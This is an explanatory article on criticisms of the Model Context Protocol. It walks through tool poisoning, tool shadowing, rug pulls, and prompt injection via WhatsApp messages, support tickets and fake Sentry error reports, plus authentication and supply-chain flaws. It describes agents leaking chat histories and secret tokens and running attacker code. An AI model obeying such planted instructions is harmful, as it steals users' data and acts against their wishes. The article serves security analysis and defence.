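# "Everything Wrong with MCP": Shrivu Shankar's critique of the Model Context Protocol and what followed

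## The essay, the protocol it criticised and its reception

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. An assistant here is the application a person uses, such as Claude, ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor, with a language model inside it. MCP gives the makers of assistants and the owners of outside services a shared interface, so a calendar company does not have to write a separate connector for each assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 and promised "secure, two-way connections" in an announcement that the security firm HiddenLayer later quoted.

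In *Everything Wrong with MCP*, a blog post of 13 April, the engineer Shrivu Shankar (2025) described how this arrangement could go wrong. When an assistant with MCP tools does harm, the fault may lie with the protocol, with one badly built server or application, or with the language model, which may be unable to do what people ask of it. Shankar grouped all three kinds of fault under one title, and much of the argument over his essay has been about which kind each complaint describes.

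### How MCP handles a request

The Model Context Protocol project's documentation gives the example of a user who asks an assistant about the weather in San Francisco. The user has already connected the assistant to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data through the protocol. The assistant sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of tools, each with a name (here `weather_current`), a plain-language description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The assistant merges this list with those from the user's other connected servers and passes the combined list to the model.

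The model reads the descriptions together with the user's question and, if one of the tools looks useful, writes a call containing the tool's name and the inputs "San Francisco" and "imperial". The model cannot run the tool itself, so the assistant intercepts the call, finds the server that offers the tool and forwards the call as a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns a result, usually text. The assistant adds that result to the conversation, where it takes up part of the context window. This window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once, counted in word fragments called "tokens". The model then answers the user or calls another tool.

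Text from the server therefore reaches the model in both the tool descriptions and the results. The server may also change its list of tools mid-conversation and notify the assistant, which then fetches the new list.

With the stdio transport, the assistant starts a local server as a program on the user's own computer and exchanges messages with it. Claude Desktop starts a file-system server this way. A remote server, such as the software company Sentry's, runs on its provider's machines and receives requests over the web. It typically serves many users, so it needs a way to identify who sent each request.

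Models could call tools before MCP existed. In plain tool calling, an application's developer writes the tool descriptions and the code that runs the tools into the application. Shankar granted that MCP "sort of is" the same thing, plus a specification of the networking between assistants and tool servers. According to Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on a security blog, the main difference is that an MCP assistant discovers its tools at run time by asking the server. This affects security because a developer knows what is in the descriptions they wrote, but an MCP user picks the servers, and a stranger may have written the text that the model reads.

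MCP's maintainers publish the specification in dated versions, so a criticism of one version may not apply to later ones. Shankar wrote his essay eighteen days after the version of 26 March 2025. In that version, an opening handshake preceded the sequence above. The July 2026 version removed the handshake, according to its announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The lead maintainers have since announced a schedule of two releases a year in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

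### The warnings of April 2025

Shankar wrote that MCP had become the de facto standard for such connections "in just the past few weeks". Security researchers were already worried. On 1 April the security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification* (2025), a warning about a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in outside text against the user's wishes. In the form Invariant named tool poisoning, an attacker hides the instructions in a tool description. Invariant called MCP's trust in those descriptions a "fundamental flaw" that had to be fixed in the protocol, the servers and the assistants. The company sells security tools for AI agents and recommended its own among the remedies, but it also published the text of its attacks so that others could try them.

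In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, published eight days later, the programmer Willison (2025) discussed Invariant's demonstrations and an earlier post by Elena Cross but reached a different diagnosis. He wrote that the vulnerabilities are not inherent to MCP and appear whenever someone gives a model tools and then exposes it to text from people the user has no reason to trust. Before Shankar published his essay, then, two serious warnings about the same attacks already differed on whether the protocol was to blame.

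### Shankar's argument

Shankar supported the protocol, and his complaints largely reflect his experience of seeing it in use. He introduced the April essay as the work of an "MCP-fan" and thought that a protocol like MCP "needed to exist". He used an assistant with an MCP server every day, chiefly to let Cursor take screenshots and read browser and job logs while he was debugging. *Meet Shrivu Shankar, VP of AI Strategy* (2025), a profile by his employer, the cybersecurity company Abnormal AI, describes his rise from student intern to head of its machine-learning architecture in four years. His later post *How I Use Every Claude Code Feature* (2025) adds that part of his team builds the tooling for the company's AI coding assistants, which use several billion tokens a month.

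He grouped his criticisms under four headings. "Protocol Security" covers the late and disputed addition of authentication, how easily local servers lead people to run a stranger's code, and how commonly servers execute whatever input they receive. Under "UI/UX Limitations", he objected that MCP had no way to separate harmless tools from irreversible ones or to control the cost of long results, and that plain text is poorly suited to tasks such as booking a car, where users need to see exactly what will happen. "LLM Security" covers servers whose text overrides the user's wishes, private data that leaks through ordinary tool use, and agents that combine documents an employee is allowed to read into conclusions the employee was never meant to reach. Under "LLM Limitations", he argued that models become less reliable and more expensive as users add tools, and that a generic set of tools often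 cannot answer the user's question.

Despite the essay's title, Shankar asked very little of the protocol's designers. He suggested a maximum length for tool results. He expected clever tool design to solve many of the interface problems, for instance by returning a link that the user has to click before anything happens. He concluded that the protocol should make normal use secure, the application should teach and protect its users, and users should understand what they are choosing. He thought all four problems would probably need work from all three.

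The essay's evidence is uneven. Some of it is first-hand, including working demonstrations that Shankar put online. Other parts are scenarios, and he acknowledged this for at least one of them, describing an attack through a single row in a company's database as possible "although difficult".

### Reception

Readers discussed the essay the same day on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A stored copy of the thread shows 516 points and 223 comments. Shankar answered some of the critics there as sshh12 (2025), in *Everything wrong with MCP*. Two of the objections concern the essay as a whole.

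A commenter, seuros, asked whether Shankar had read the specification, saying that everything he wanted was "already a recommendation". Shankar replied that a recommendation is not an enforceable part of the protocol, that developers may not have implemented it, and that he had written about what he saw in practice. He added that he did not think the specification alone had to solve these problems. The suggestion that he had not read the specification is weak, because the essay mentions the advice that applications should ask users to confirm actions.

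The text then in force, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), mostly supports his criticism. In standards documents, a capitalised MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks advice that a developer may set aside for a good reason. The text used SHOULD for letting a human refuse tool calls, showing users a tool's inputs before sending them, and checking the results before the model reads them. The MUSTs in the security section applied to servers, which had to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Those requirements could help an honest but careless server author, but a malicious one would ignore them, and the assistant-side safeguards that might then have protected the user were all optional.

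Invariant Labs had already found that Cursor, a popular assistant, fell short of the advice. When its researchers attacked Cursor with a poisoned tool, Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog hid most of what the tool was about to send, including a private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other machines. The finding covered one product at one time, but it showed the gap Shankar meant. Four days before the essay, Willison had quoted the same passage of the specification and urged developers to treat its SHOULDs as MUSTs.

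seuros was closer to the truth than Shankar on one point, tool risk. Shankar wrote that MCP has "no concept or controls for tool-risk levels", but the March 2025 version let servers attach optional annotations describing how a tool behaves. Assistants had to distrust these annotations unless they trusted the server, so they were no defence against an attacker, but an honest server could have used them to warn that a tool deletes files. Shankar did not overlook any recommendation about the cost of long results, because the page on tools contained none.

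A `tools/call` request contains a tool's name and inputs, but nothing that shows whether a person approved the call. In MCP's general security principles, its designers had asked for explicit user consent before any tool runs and acknowledged that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. Stricter wording, with a MUST, would have given customers and reviewers a useful standard to hold an assistant to, but the server still could not have checked for approval. Shankar's reply is therefore more convincing as a description of practice than as a criticism of the protocol. The maintainers have left the sentence alone. The human in the loop is a SHOULD in both the original specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), and the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

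The other general objection is that the dangers come from agents and have little to do with MCP. A commenter called sixhobbits wrote that the passage on employees using an assistant to draw inferences from Slack messages shows that agents can be dangerous, but that calling this a fault of MCP was "disingenuous", since people can do bad things with HTTP and SSH too. The commenter thought it would be more interesting to see how an attacker could use MCP against people who were using it as intended.

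Shankar had already conceded part of this in the essay. He warns at the start that some of the issues may not be specific to MCP, and at the end he suggests a better title, "potential problems with connecting LLMs with data", joking that OpenAI's o1 model had told him nobody would click on it.

The objection is right about the Slack example, since an assistant with a built-in Slack search would permit the same inferences without MCP. It is also right about most of "LLM Limitations", because a model that performs poorly with fifty tools will do so however they are supplied. Willison's diagnosis extends the point to prompt injection in general. But the essay also contains what sixhobbits asked for. Shankar describes a server that rewrites its tool descriptions after the user has approved them (a "rug pull"), and a malicious tool whose name imitates the assistant's own tool for writing files.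 Both attacks work against someone using MCP as intended, and both depend on an outsider supplying the descriptions at run time, which an outsider can't do if the developer has fixed the tools in the application's own code. The objection therefore supports a shorter essay with a narrower title, but it weakens the security sections much less than the rest.

Other commenters thought Shankar too lenient. One rejected his view that it had been fair to leave authentication out of the first version, and another called the standard "riddled with horrific security issues". A few were unconcerned, saying that the most popular protocol is not always the best and that sometimes "worse is better". Dash (2025) argued this at more length in May, calling MCP a "vibe protocol" and saying that slightly under-specified protocols win when everybody adopts them quickly. Dash has been proved right about adoption,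 as in July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits. This does not answer Shankar's critique, because he never predicted that MCP would fail, and his worries become more serious as more people use it.

Few later writers visibly build on the essay. One set of personal notes, *MCP has fundamental security and UX problems*, places it beside Willison's analysis of the "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) and rates Shankar's the more systematic catalogue. The notes also compare MCP unfavourably with Android's permission system. Willison (2025) recommended Shankar's later guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and quoted its proposal for a smaller role for MCP. By then Shankar had moved most of his own tools off the protocol, but he wrote in the guide that MCP was not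 dead and linked to the April essay.

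## Authentication and code run on the user's machine

*Everything Wrong with MCP* opens with three complaints, which concern logins, downloaded software and careless handling of input. They do not depend on a language model malfunctioning. Shankar called them "non-AI related" and said two of them were not really novel. Web developers have struggled with these problems for decades, and he argued that MCP made the old mistakes easier to repeat.

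### Who is calling, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. An employee might log in successfully but not be allowed to open the payroll. Programmers shorten both words to "auth", as Shankar did when he wrote that MCP "initially didn't define an auth spec". Every server author therefore had to improvise, and the results ranged from cumbersome logins to no protection for sensitive data.

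In the Hacker News thread on *Everything Wrong with MCP*, the commenter throw1290381290 denied that anything was missing, arguing that a remote MCP server is a web service and can be secured by any method that secures web services. Shankar conceded most of this, but replied that the choice had been between standardised and unstandardised security, not between security and none. The commenter is right about authentication but underrates the value of a common method. An assistant has to connect to servers its makers have never heard of, and it cannot log in to a server whose authentication method it does not support.

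Authorisation is harder, as another commenter, jacobr1, explained with an example from work. If a company connects its web chat assistant to its Google Drive through one broad account, everyone who uses the chat can reach files they could not open themselves. Putting the user's permissions into the tool call would not help, because the model writes the call and injected text can change what it writes. The permissions need to go from the user to each service through a separate channel that the model cannot alter. jacobr1 considered the lack of such a channel a gap in the available tooling, not a weakness of MCP "as such".

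### How the authorisation rules changed

The original November 2024 version of MCP had no authorisation framework. The March 2025 edition of Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists the first one, which builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the standard behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. When an assistant contacts a protected server without credentials, the server refuses, and the assistant opens a browser page where the user logs in and approves the connection. The login service sends back a short-lived code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token, a string that it attaches to every later request. The server can then reject anyone without a token. The token is sent in the header of the web request, outside the text that the model reads and writes. This provided much of the separate channel jacobr1 wanted, at least between the assistant and the first server.

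The March version left each MCP server to handle logins and issue tokens itself. Companies that already had a login system had little use for another in every server, which was one source of the discontent Shankar mentioned. In June 2025 the maintainers moved both jobs to a separate authorisation server. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, presented the revision as a way to make MCP "more compatible with existing OAuth systems".

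The June 2025 version also dealt with a form of token theft. If a user connects an assistant to an honest server and a malicious one, and a token issued for either works at both, the malicious server can use the token it receives at the honest one. Since that version, an assistant has had to name the server it wants a token for, a change the Model Context Protocol project attributed to this danger. The server must reject any token that the login service issued for another server.

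Many MCP servers must call another service, such as a company database, and the easiest way is to forward the user's token. A commenter in the April thread, RamblingCTO, described passing the token "on to the backend" as evidence that authentication was no great problem. By November 2025 MCP's rules prohibited servers from forwarding tokens to other services, because the other service might take the token as proof that the MCP server had already checked the request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because a program with authority ends up using it for someone who has none. The server must now obtain a separate token for the other service. The gap jacobr1 described is therefore narrower, but a user's permissions still extend beyond the first server only if its developer arranges this second authorisation.

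Impersonation was the other concern that November. An authorisation server needs to know which assistant is asking for access, but Carleton (2025) pointed out in *Evolving OAuth Client Registration in the Model Context Protocol* that the two often have no earlier relationship. Under the older method, an assistant registered itself automatically. The November edition of Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) recommends a newer method that uses a web address as the assistant's identity. The authorisation server fetches a document from that address that lists where it may send login codes, so an impostor cannot use a known assistant's name and have the codes sent to its own website. An impostor running on the user's own computer can still impersonate the assistant, and according to the specification this is difficult to detect. The same version let an assistant request permissions step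 by step, as tasks need them, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen token.

The July 2026 version of the protocol, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), addresses a risk to assistants that deal with several authorisation servers. An attacker who controls one of the servers can try to make the assistant send it an authorisation code that came from an honest one. Assistants must now check that the sender named in the response is the one they expected before they redeem the code. The protection is incomplete because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says only that authorisation servers SHOULD name themselves. If a server neither names itself nor advertises that it does, the assistant still redeems the code. The maintainers expect to change the SHOULD to a MUST in a later version.

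The July version also removed protocol-level sessions, including the session identifier that an attacker could steal to pose as a connected user. A server that keeps data between calls now creates its own reference to that data, and the server's developer has to make the reference safe. Meiri, a researcher at the network company Akamai, warned before the release that the new design would leave critical security boundaries entirely to developers.

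This work helps only those who adopt it. Authorisation was still optional in July 2026, which is sensible because some servers, such as one that reports the weather, need no login. But *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency published that May, describes how a developer might put up an unrestricted weather server and later reuse it for sensitive data about people or assets at the same locations. The agency also noted that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers, and these servers won't benefit from a new version of the specification unless someone updates them.

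Few counts of unprotected servers exist, and they are hard to compare. In July 2025 the security company Knostic searched Shodan, an index of machines connected to the internet, and found 1,862 exposed MCP servers. CloudSEK, another security company, reports that Knostic checked 119 of them by hand, about one in sixteen, and that every one listed its tools to a caller who had not logged in. A caller who can list tools cannot necessarily run them, but the result suggests that open servers were then the norm on the public internet. Ten months later the NSA wrote, without giving a figure, that many implementations "omit authentication entirely".

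### Programs on the user's own computer

The specification advises against using OAuth with the stdio transport, so a local server instead takes its credentials from settings on the user's computer. One commenter, mehdibl, told Shankar that "Stdio is secure". It is secure in the sense that a stdio server exchanges messages only with the assistant that started it, so a stranger on the network cannot call it. But Shankar was worried about the server itself. Many integrations tell users to download and run code, which he called a "low-friction path" to an attack on people with little technical knowledge. The MCP project agrees about the risk, and its security policy states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the transport is not a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can access).

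In February 2026 the security company Straiker reported that attackers had copied a genuine MCP server for health data from the Oura ring, created fake GitHub contributors to make the copy look trustworthy, and submitted it to a public directory of servers. The copy installed software that steals passwords. CloudSEK identifies an earlier server, postmark-mcp, from September 2025, as the first malicious MCP server in the wild. Both cases support Shankar's warning, although the same trick works with any software that people download because they trust a listing.

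OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described a different danger in April 2026. MCP's official developer kits contain a function that takes a command, runs it, and then checks whether the resulting program is an MCP server. If it isn't, the function returns an error, but the command has already run. This is dangerous only when an application accepts the command from someone other than its developer.

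OX Security's technical account describes several such applications. Langflow, an IBM-owned tool meant to run on users' own machines, had more than 915 copies on the public internet. A visitor could reach the MCP settings without logging in and take over the machine. OX reported this in January 2026 and waited until March for a direct acknowledgement. In the code editor Windsurf, a malicious web page could lead the model to add a server to the configuration file, and the editor then started that server with no further action by the user. OX ran commands on six live platforms in all. It also submitted a harmless test version of a malicious server to eleven directories, and nine accepted it.

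OX reported more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, a count of machines visible on Shodan, and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total", an estimate of the maximum. Neither figure shows growth since Knostic's scan, because Knostic counted MCP servers that responded to unauthenticated requests, while the machines OX describes mostly run applications that start MCP servers.

Anthropic declined to change the design. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes its reply, which called the behaviour an explicit part of how stdio servers work and "a secure default". The blog's author promotes a competing tool, and *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that this account of Anthropic's position comes from OX. Two other makers of MCP software, LangChain and FastMCP, largely agreed with Anthropic, and LangChain added that application authors must check input from untrusted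 sources. According to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, Anthropic's only visible action was new security guidance recommending that developers use such adapters "with caution".

Anthropic is right that the function is meant to start a program, which is the purpose of the stdio transport. Every major programming language has a function that does the same, and letting strangers supply the command is the application's mistake. OX replies that dozens of teams made that mistake with the same kits, which gave them no warning. A change in the kits would also reach every project that depends on them. Saleme wrote of Anthropic, "They're right. And that's the problem," siding with both in *Anthropic says MCP command execution is expected behavior*.

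OX's best evidence for a central fix is Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. Its developers had foreseen the danger and permitted only certain commands, but OX got past the filter in a single step, using a permitted command that can itself run others. This counts against OX's own proposal to put a list of allowed commands in the kits, since the programs that normally launch MCP servers can also run other commands. A better suggestion was a setting that developers must switch on before a kit will accept commands from outside. Careless developers could still switch it on, but it would make the risk visible to whoever reviews the code, with little extra work. This fix would change the kits and leave the protocol's messages as they are, so OX overstates the problem when it describes a vulnerability "at the core" of MCP. The setting also would not have helped the victims of the Oura copy, who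 chose to run it. The OX proposal that fits their case would require directories to accept only servers signed by a verified developer.

### Servers that trust their input

Shankar's last complaint in this group was that servers often execute whatever they receive. He was unsure how much to blame their developers, and asked whether it is a vulnerability if users want to run arbitrary commands on their own machines. Perhaps it isn't for a local server with one user, but it is more clearly a vulnerability when the server can access things that the caller cannot.

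Server-side request forgery is one such flaw. It occurs when a tool fetches a web address without checking where it leads. An attacker who can't reach a company's private network supplies an address inside it, and the server, which does have access, makes the request. With MCP, the attacker may not need access to the tool, because text that the model reads can cause the model to supply the address.

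Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang have all fixed this flaw in MCP servers. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, found all five cases. Google's flaw, rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity, was in a server that connects assistants to databases. JPMorgan's was in a server for searching documentation, where one tool checked addresses against a list of approved sites but another fetched any address. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, have unresolved findings.

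In May 2026 he had argued that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. They did, but the prediction was fairly safe because request forgery is an old and common flaw in ordinary web services. Five finds by someone looking for it also do not show how many servers are free of it. The security company BlueRock examined more than 7,000 MCP servers and found a similar exposure in 36.7% of them, though CloudTweaks (2026) warns that the figure applies only to the pattern BlueRock scanned for and the servers it chose. The JPMorgan case suggests carelessness more than a structural problem in MCP, since the safe tool and the unsafe one used the same protocol.

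Experienced teams have made similar errors. Akamai's researchers found flaws in three MCP servers for databases, including unchecked text in database queries and missing authentication. One of the three received the maximum severity score of 10. Anthropic's server for the version-control system Git had three flaws that together let an attacker run code. Shankar's observation about carelessly written servers has held up well, as has his reluctance to call the problem new.

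### What the NSA assigns to whom

The NSA's guidance is the most careful official attempt to separate the protocol's gaps from the duties of developers who build on it. According to the agency, MCP defines no way to tie a session to an identity or to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. jacobr1 had found much the same features missing a year earlier. The agency adds that MCP relies on the encryption of the underlying connection and cannot itself verify that a message is unaltered. An approved server can also often gain new abilities without the user approving it again.

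The NSA's list of duties for implementers is longer. They should check every input against its expected form and context, confine each tool to the files and networks it needs, and record every call with the identities involved. The agency also tells organisations to scan their own networks for unauthorised MCP servers. It prefers local servers for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. An organisation that follows this advice takes on the risk of running the code itself, which makes confining the tools more important. Overall, the NSA judges MCP's security to be "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

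The NSA was too harsh on one point when it wrote that the core specification mandates nothing about the life cycle of tokens. The November 2025 text, which the NSA cites, requires authorisation servers to keep replacing the long-lived tokens of assistants that cannot store a secret safely. The July 2026 version has since removed the sessions that the NSA feared could be hijacked, but authorisation is still optional, and whoever runs a local server is still responsible for confining it.

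## Instructions hidden in tools and data

Shankar's central complaint applies even to servers with sound logins and careful code, because the danger is in the text that reaches the model. *Everything Wrong with MCP* does not set the argument out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
2. Assistants give tool descriptions high authority, often treating them as part of the system prompt (the standing instructions that an assistant's maker gives the model).
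3. Under MCP, outsiders write those descriptions.
4. An outsider can therefore steer the model against the user's wishes.

The conclusion follows if "can" means that such attacks sometimes work, which is all Shankar needed to show. Responsibility is harder to assign, because language models confuse instructions with data, the makers of assistants decide how much authority to give tool descriptions, and MCP lets outsiders write those descriptions.

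### Malicious servers

Shankar tested the argument on Cursor by building a tool that, once a user added it, made the agent insert backdoors (hidden ways into a program) into the code it was writing, without telling the user. He also wrote that he "consistently" extracted assistants' system prompts through tools. These were demonstrations, and he gave no success rates.

A poisoned tool can influence the model without ever running, because an assistant passes tool descriptions to the model as soon as it connects to a server. The security company Trail of Bits named this "line jumping" in *Jumping the line* (2025), published eight days after Shankar's essay. Assistants keep their connections to different servers separate, but this does not prevent the attack, because the same model receives the text from all the servers and can carry out one server's attack on another.

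A malicious server can also imitate a trusted tool. In Shankar's example, it offers `write_secure_file` so that the model might choose it over the assistant's own `write_file`, and the user may well approve it because the name sounds safer. A related trick, tool shadowing, changes how the model uses the trusted tool itself.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days before Shankar's essay, demonstrated shadowing. Invariant's researchers connected Cursor to a genuine WhatsApp server and to their own server, which offered a fact of the day. The fact tool's description contained instructions for the model to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number instead and to include the user's earlier chats. When the user next sent a message, Cursor sent the chat history to that number through the genuine server, even though the fact tool never ran. Sandboxing the malicious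 server would not have prevented this, because the server did nothing on the user's computer except supply text.

### Changes after approval

Invariant's fact tool had a harmless description when the user approved it, but the server substituted the malicious one the second time it started. This is a rug pull in Shankar's narrow sense, which covers only changes to tool names and descriptions. Other writers use the term for almost any software that becomes harmful after people have come to rely on it. The difference matters because a defence that monitors tool descriptions will miss changes made elsewhere.

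MCPoison, a flaw in Cursor, is one of the cases outside Shankar's definition. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) demonstrated it for the security company Check Point in *CVE-2025-54136*. A project can contain a file listing the MCP servers Cursor should start and the command for each. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once and afterwards checked only its name. Anyone who could edit a shared project could submit a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with one that gave them control of the colleague's machine. The new command ran every time the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again.

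The fault was in Cursor's approval system. The attack did not change any tool description or depend on a model reading anything. Cursor fixed the flaw within two weeks of Check Point's report, and it now asks for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space. *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, the security company Tenable's guide to this flaw and a related one, states that nobody exploited either before the researchers reported them.

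The postmark-mcp case of September 2025 was a real attack. Postmark is an email-sending service, and its MCP server lets an assistant send messages through it. An outsider copied the server's code and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Postmark had not published its own server on npm and had no part in the copy. According to Koi, the security company that found the attack, the first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, confirms the version and the method.

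Koi's estimate of the damage, 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations, is an acknowledged guess that assumes 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in active use. Koi also describes a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, but users had very little time to come to trust this one. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later. It puts total downloads at 1,643.

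This was a rug pull only in a loose sense, because the change was in the server's code and the model kept calling an email tool that appeared to work normally. Ordinary software libraries have the same weakness, but an assistant may call such a tool many times a day with nobody watching.

The Deadbugz campaign fits Shankar's definition exactly. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes how Pillar Security, another security company, found it in August 2026. The server offered two tools, for formatting and summarising text, and counted each user's calls. A reviewer who tried it once or twice would have seen nothing wrong, but after three calls it began returning different tool descriptions. These contained instructions for the model to look for login keys and cloud credentials and not mention doing so.

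To spread the server, a single GitHub account submitted 23 proposed changes to unrelated software projects in 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the server to a project's MCP settings. When Pillar reviewed them, the projects had closed nineteen without merging them, and four were still open. Pillar reported no victims. Deadbugz was a real attempt to use the method Invariant had demonstrated sixteen months earlier, but it is not evidence that rug pulls of this kind have done much damage.

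### Instructions in other people's data

Even if a user installs only honest servers, those servers can fetch text that contains harmful instructions, so an attacker does not need to write a tool description. Shankar called this "forth-party" [sic] prompt injection because the text comes from someone the user may not know is involved.

Invariant had already demonstrated such an attack when Shankar published. An addition to its WhatsApp post on 9 April described a version that needed no malicious server, only a WhatsApp message containing instructions sent to the target. When the assistant listed recent chats, the model read the message and leaked the user's contacts. This took more work than the poisoned description, because the original wording failed and the researchers had to disguise the message as part of the data around it. They suggested that training may teach models to give tool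 results less weight than tool descriptions. That would support Shankar's premise about the authority of descriptions, but it is a guess from one set-up, and the attack still worked.

Shankar's own example was a hypothetical attack involving the MCP server of Supabase, a database hosting company. The server lets a coding assistant query databases hosted there. An attacker opens an account with a company that uses the server and fills a text field with a fake database error containing "repair" instructions. If a developer's assistant later reads the text, the model may follow the instructions and change the database or run code. Shankar claimed that the attack was possible but difficult, and that the attacker would need some luck.

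Less than three months later, the security company General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack on a test database. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's account. The attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant. When a developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, the model reads the instructions, copies a table of secret access tokens and posts it as a reply in the ticket, where the attacker can read it. The method was the same as in Shankar's example, but the aim was to steal data rather than change it or run code. The attack also needed less luck than Shankar had supposed, because listing support tickets is a routine request.

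This was not a breach, and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also denied that MCP bypasses the database rules on who can see which rows. That is correct, because General Analysis had connected the assistant through an account exempt from those rules, but the rules would not have protected a developer who used the same set-up. Supabase admitted that its early defences were insufficient. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, and had tested these on weaker models, but the warnings only reduced the risk. Its main advice now is never to connect an agent to live customer data.

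CurXecute, the other Cursor flaw in Tenable's guide, was also shown in a demonstration. The security company AIM Security showed that a message on Slack, the workplace chat service, could lead Cursor to rewrite its own list of MCP servers and run a command the attacker had added to the list. Shankar had foreseen this route too, noting that an attacker could run code through "certain benign config files".

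The essay's other suggestion, an error message with a "suggested fix", closely resembles an attack from June 2026, except that Shankar expected the user to run the fix and in the attack an AI agent ran it. Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. A website's public code contains a key for sending these reports, so anyone can send a false one. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how its researchers sent reports containing an invented fix. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with the error, Sentry's MCP server passed it the report, and the agent downloaded and ran the researchers' program with the developer's privileges.

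Tenet counted 2,388 exposed organisations and saw more than 100 agents act on its reports. It calls this "controlled testing", but it also confirmed that agents ran the code at real organisations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Tenet was the attacker, so this is still a demonstration, but it is stronger evidence than a laboratory test. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents ran the code even when told to ignore it. Tenet sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in its claim that only monitoring the agent as it runs can catch the attack.

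Tenet's diagnosis is not quite consistent. It blames Sentry for accepting reports from anyone and returning them through its server as trusted output, but also calls the flaw "a limitation of the models themselves". Both explanations are partly right. Sentry could make attacks harder by marking or filtering suspicious reports, but an error report has to contain text from outside the company, and a model that reads that text may still follow instructions in it.

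These attacks are still possible under the protocol's July 2026 revision. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, points out that the data references that replaced sessions appear in the conversation, where injected text can expose or replace them. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, wants servers to check every reference on every request. Kale is warning about the design and cites no attack that has exploited it.

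### The lethal trifecta

Willison attributes many of these cases to the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with only two of the three may still misbehave, but an outsider can't use it to steal data. In the Supabase demonstration, the token table was the private data, the attacker's ticket was the untrusted content, and the reply was the way to send data out.

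This diagnosis is more practical than Shankar's premises because a user can remove one of the three conditions without anyone having to make models reliable. Willison noted that Supabase's read-only mode does this by preventing the agent from writing the stolen tokens into the ticket, and Supabase recommends turning that mode on by default. The protection works only while the agent has no other way to send the tokens out. If the user also connects an email server, the agent can read the tokens through Supabase's server and email them.

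MCP makes this problem worse because it lets users combine servers themselves. According to Willison, most attacks of this kind depend on users combining several servers, although the Supabase and GitHub servers each supplied all three conditions alone. A developer who fixes an application's tools in advance can check for the combination. MCP users add servers one at a time, and each choice may be reasonable, but nothing in a server's description shows what it will make possible alongside the others.

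The trifecta explains data theft through prompt injection but little else. Shankar's tool that put backdoors into code did harm without sending out any private data, and the postmark-mcp server needed no injected text. The trifecta also doesn't cover leaks that happen without an attacker.

### Leaks without an attacker

Shankar gives an example of an accidental leak that involves only official servers. A user connects Google Drive and the publishing service Substack to Claude and asks for a draft post about a recent medical experience. The model looks up the lab reports in Drive and includes details that the user did not mean to publish and may not notice. Searches can also leak data. If the user asks for help understanding medical records, the model may put the whole record into the query it sends to an outside search company. Shankar thought users would miss this because they associate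 leaks with writing and sending, and a search feels like reading.

His most unusual claim is that an agent with no more access than the employee who uses it can still give that employee information they should not have. An employee might ask it to infer an unannounced departure or lawsuit from executives' and lawyers' recent messages and document edits, all of them open to staff. A manager could ask it who probably wrote an anonymous complaint, based on how team members write on Slack. A salesperson could have it add up the customer accounts to estimate the quarter's earnings before the company publishes them.

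Access controls determine whether a person may open a given file, but not what they can work out from a thousand files together. Companies have relied, mostly without thinking about it, on hardly anyone having the time to do that. Shankar conceded that users could already do all of this, but argued that far more of them can now that an agent does the work. He therefore overstated his point when he described the result as data the employee should not be able to reach.

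The essay cites no real case of this. MCP does not cause the problem, since a company search product with a built-in model would allow the same questions, but it does make the sources easier to connect. The argument is still useful to whoever sets an agent's permissions, because copying the employee's own permissions, usually the safe choice, does not prevent the problem. The guess about the complaint could also be wrong, which would harm an innocent colleague.

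### User approval and risk labels

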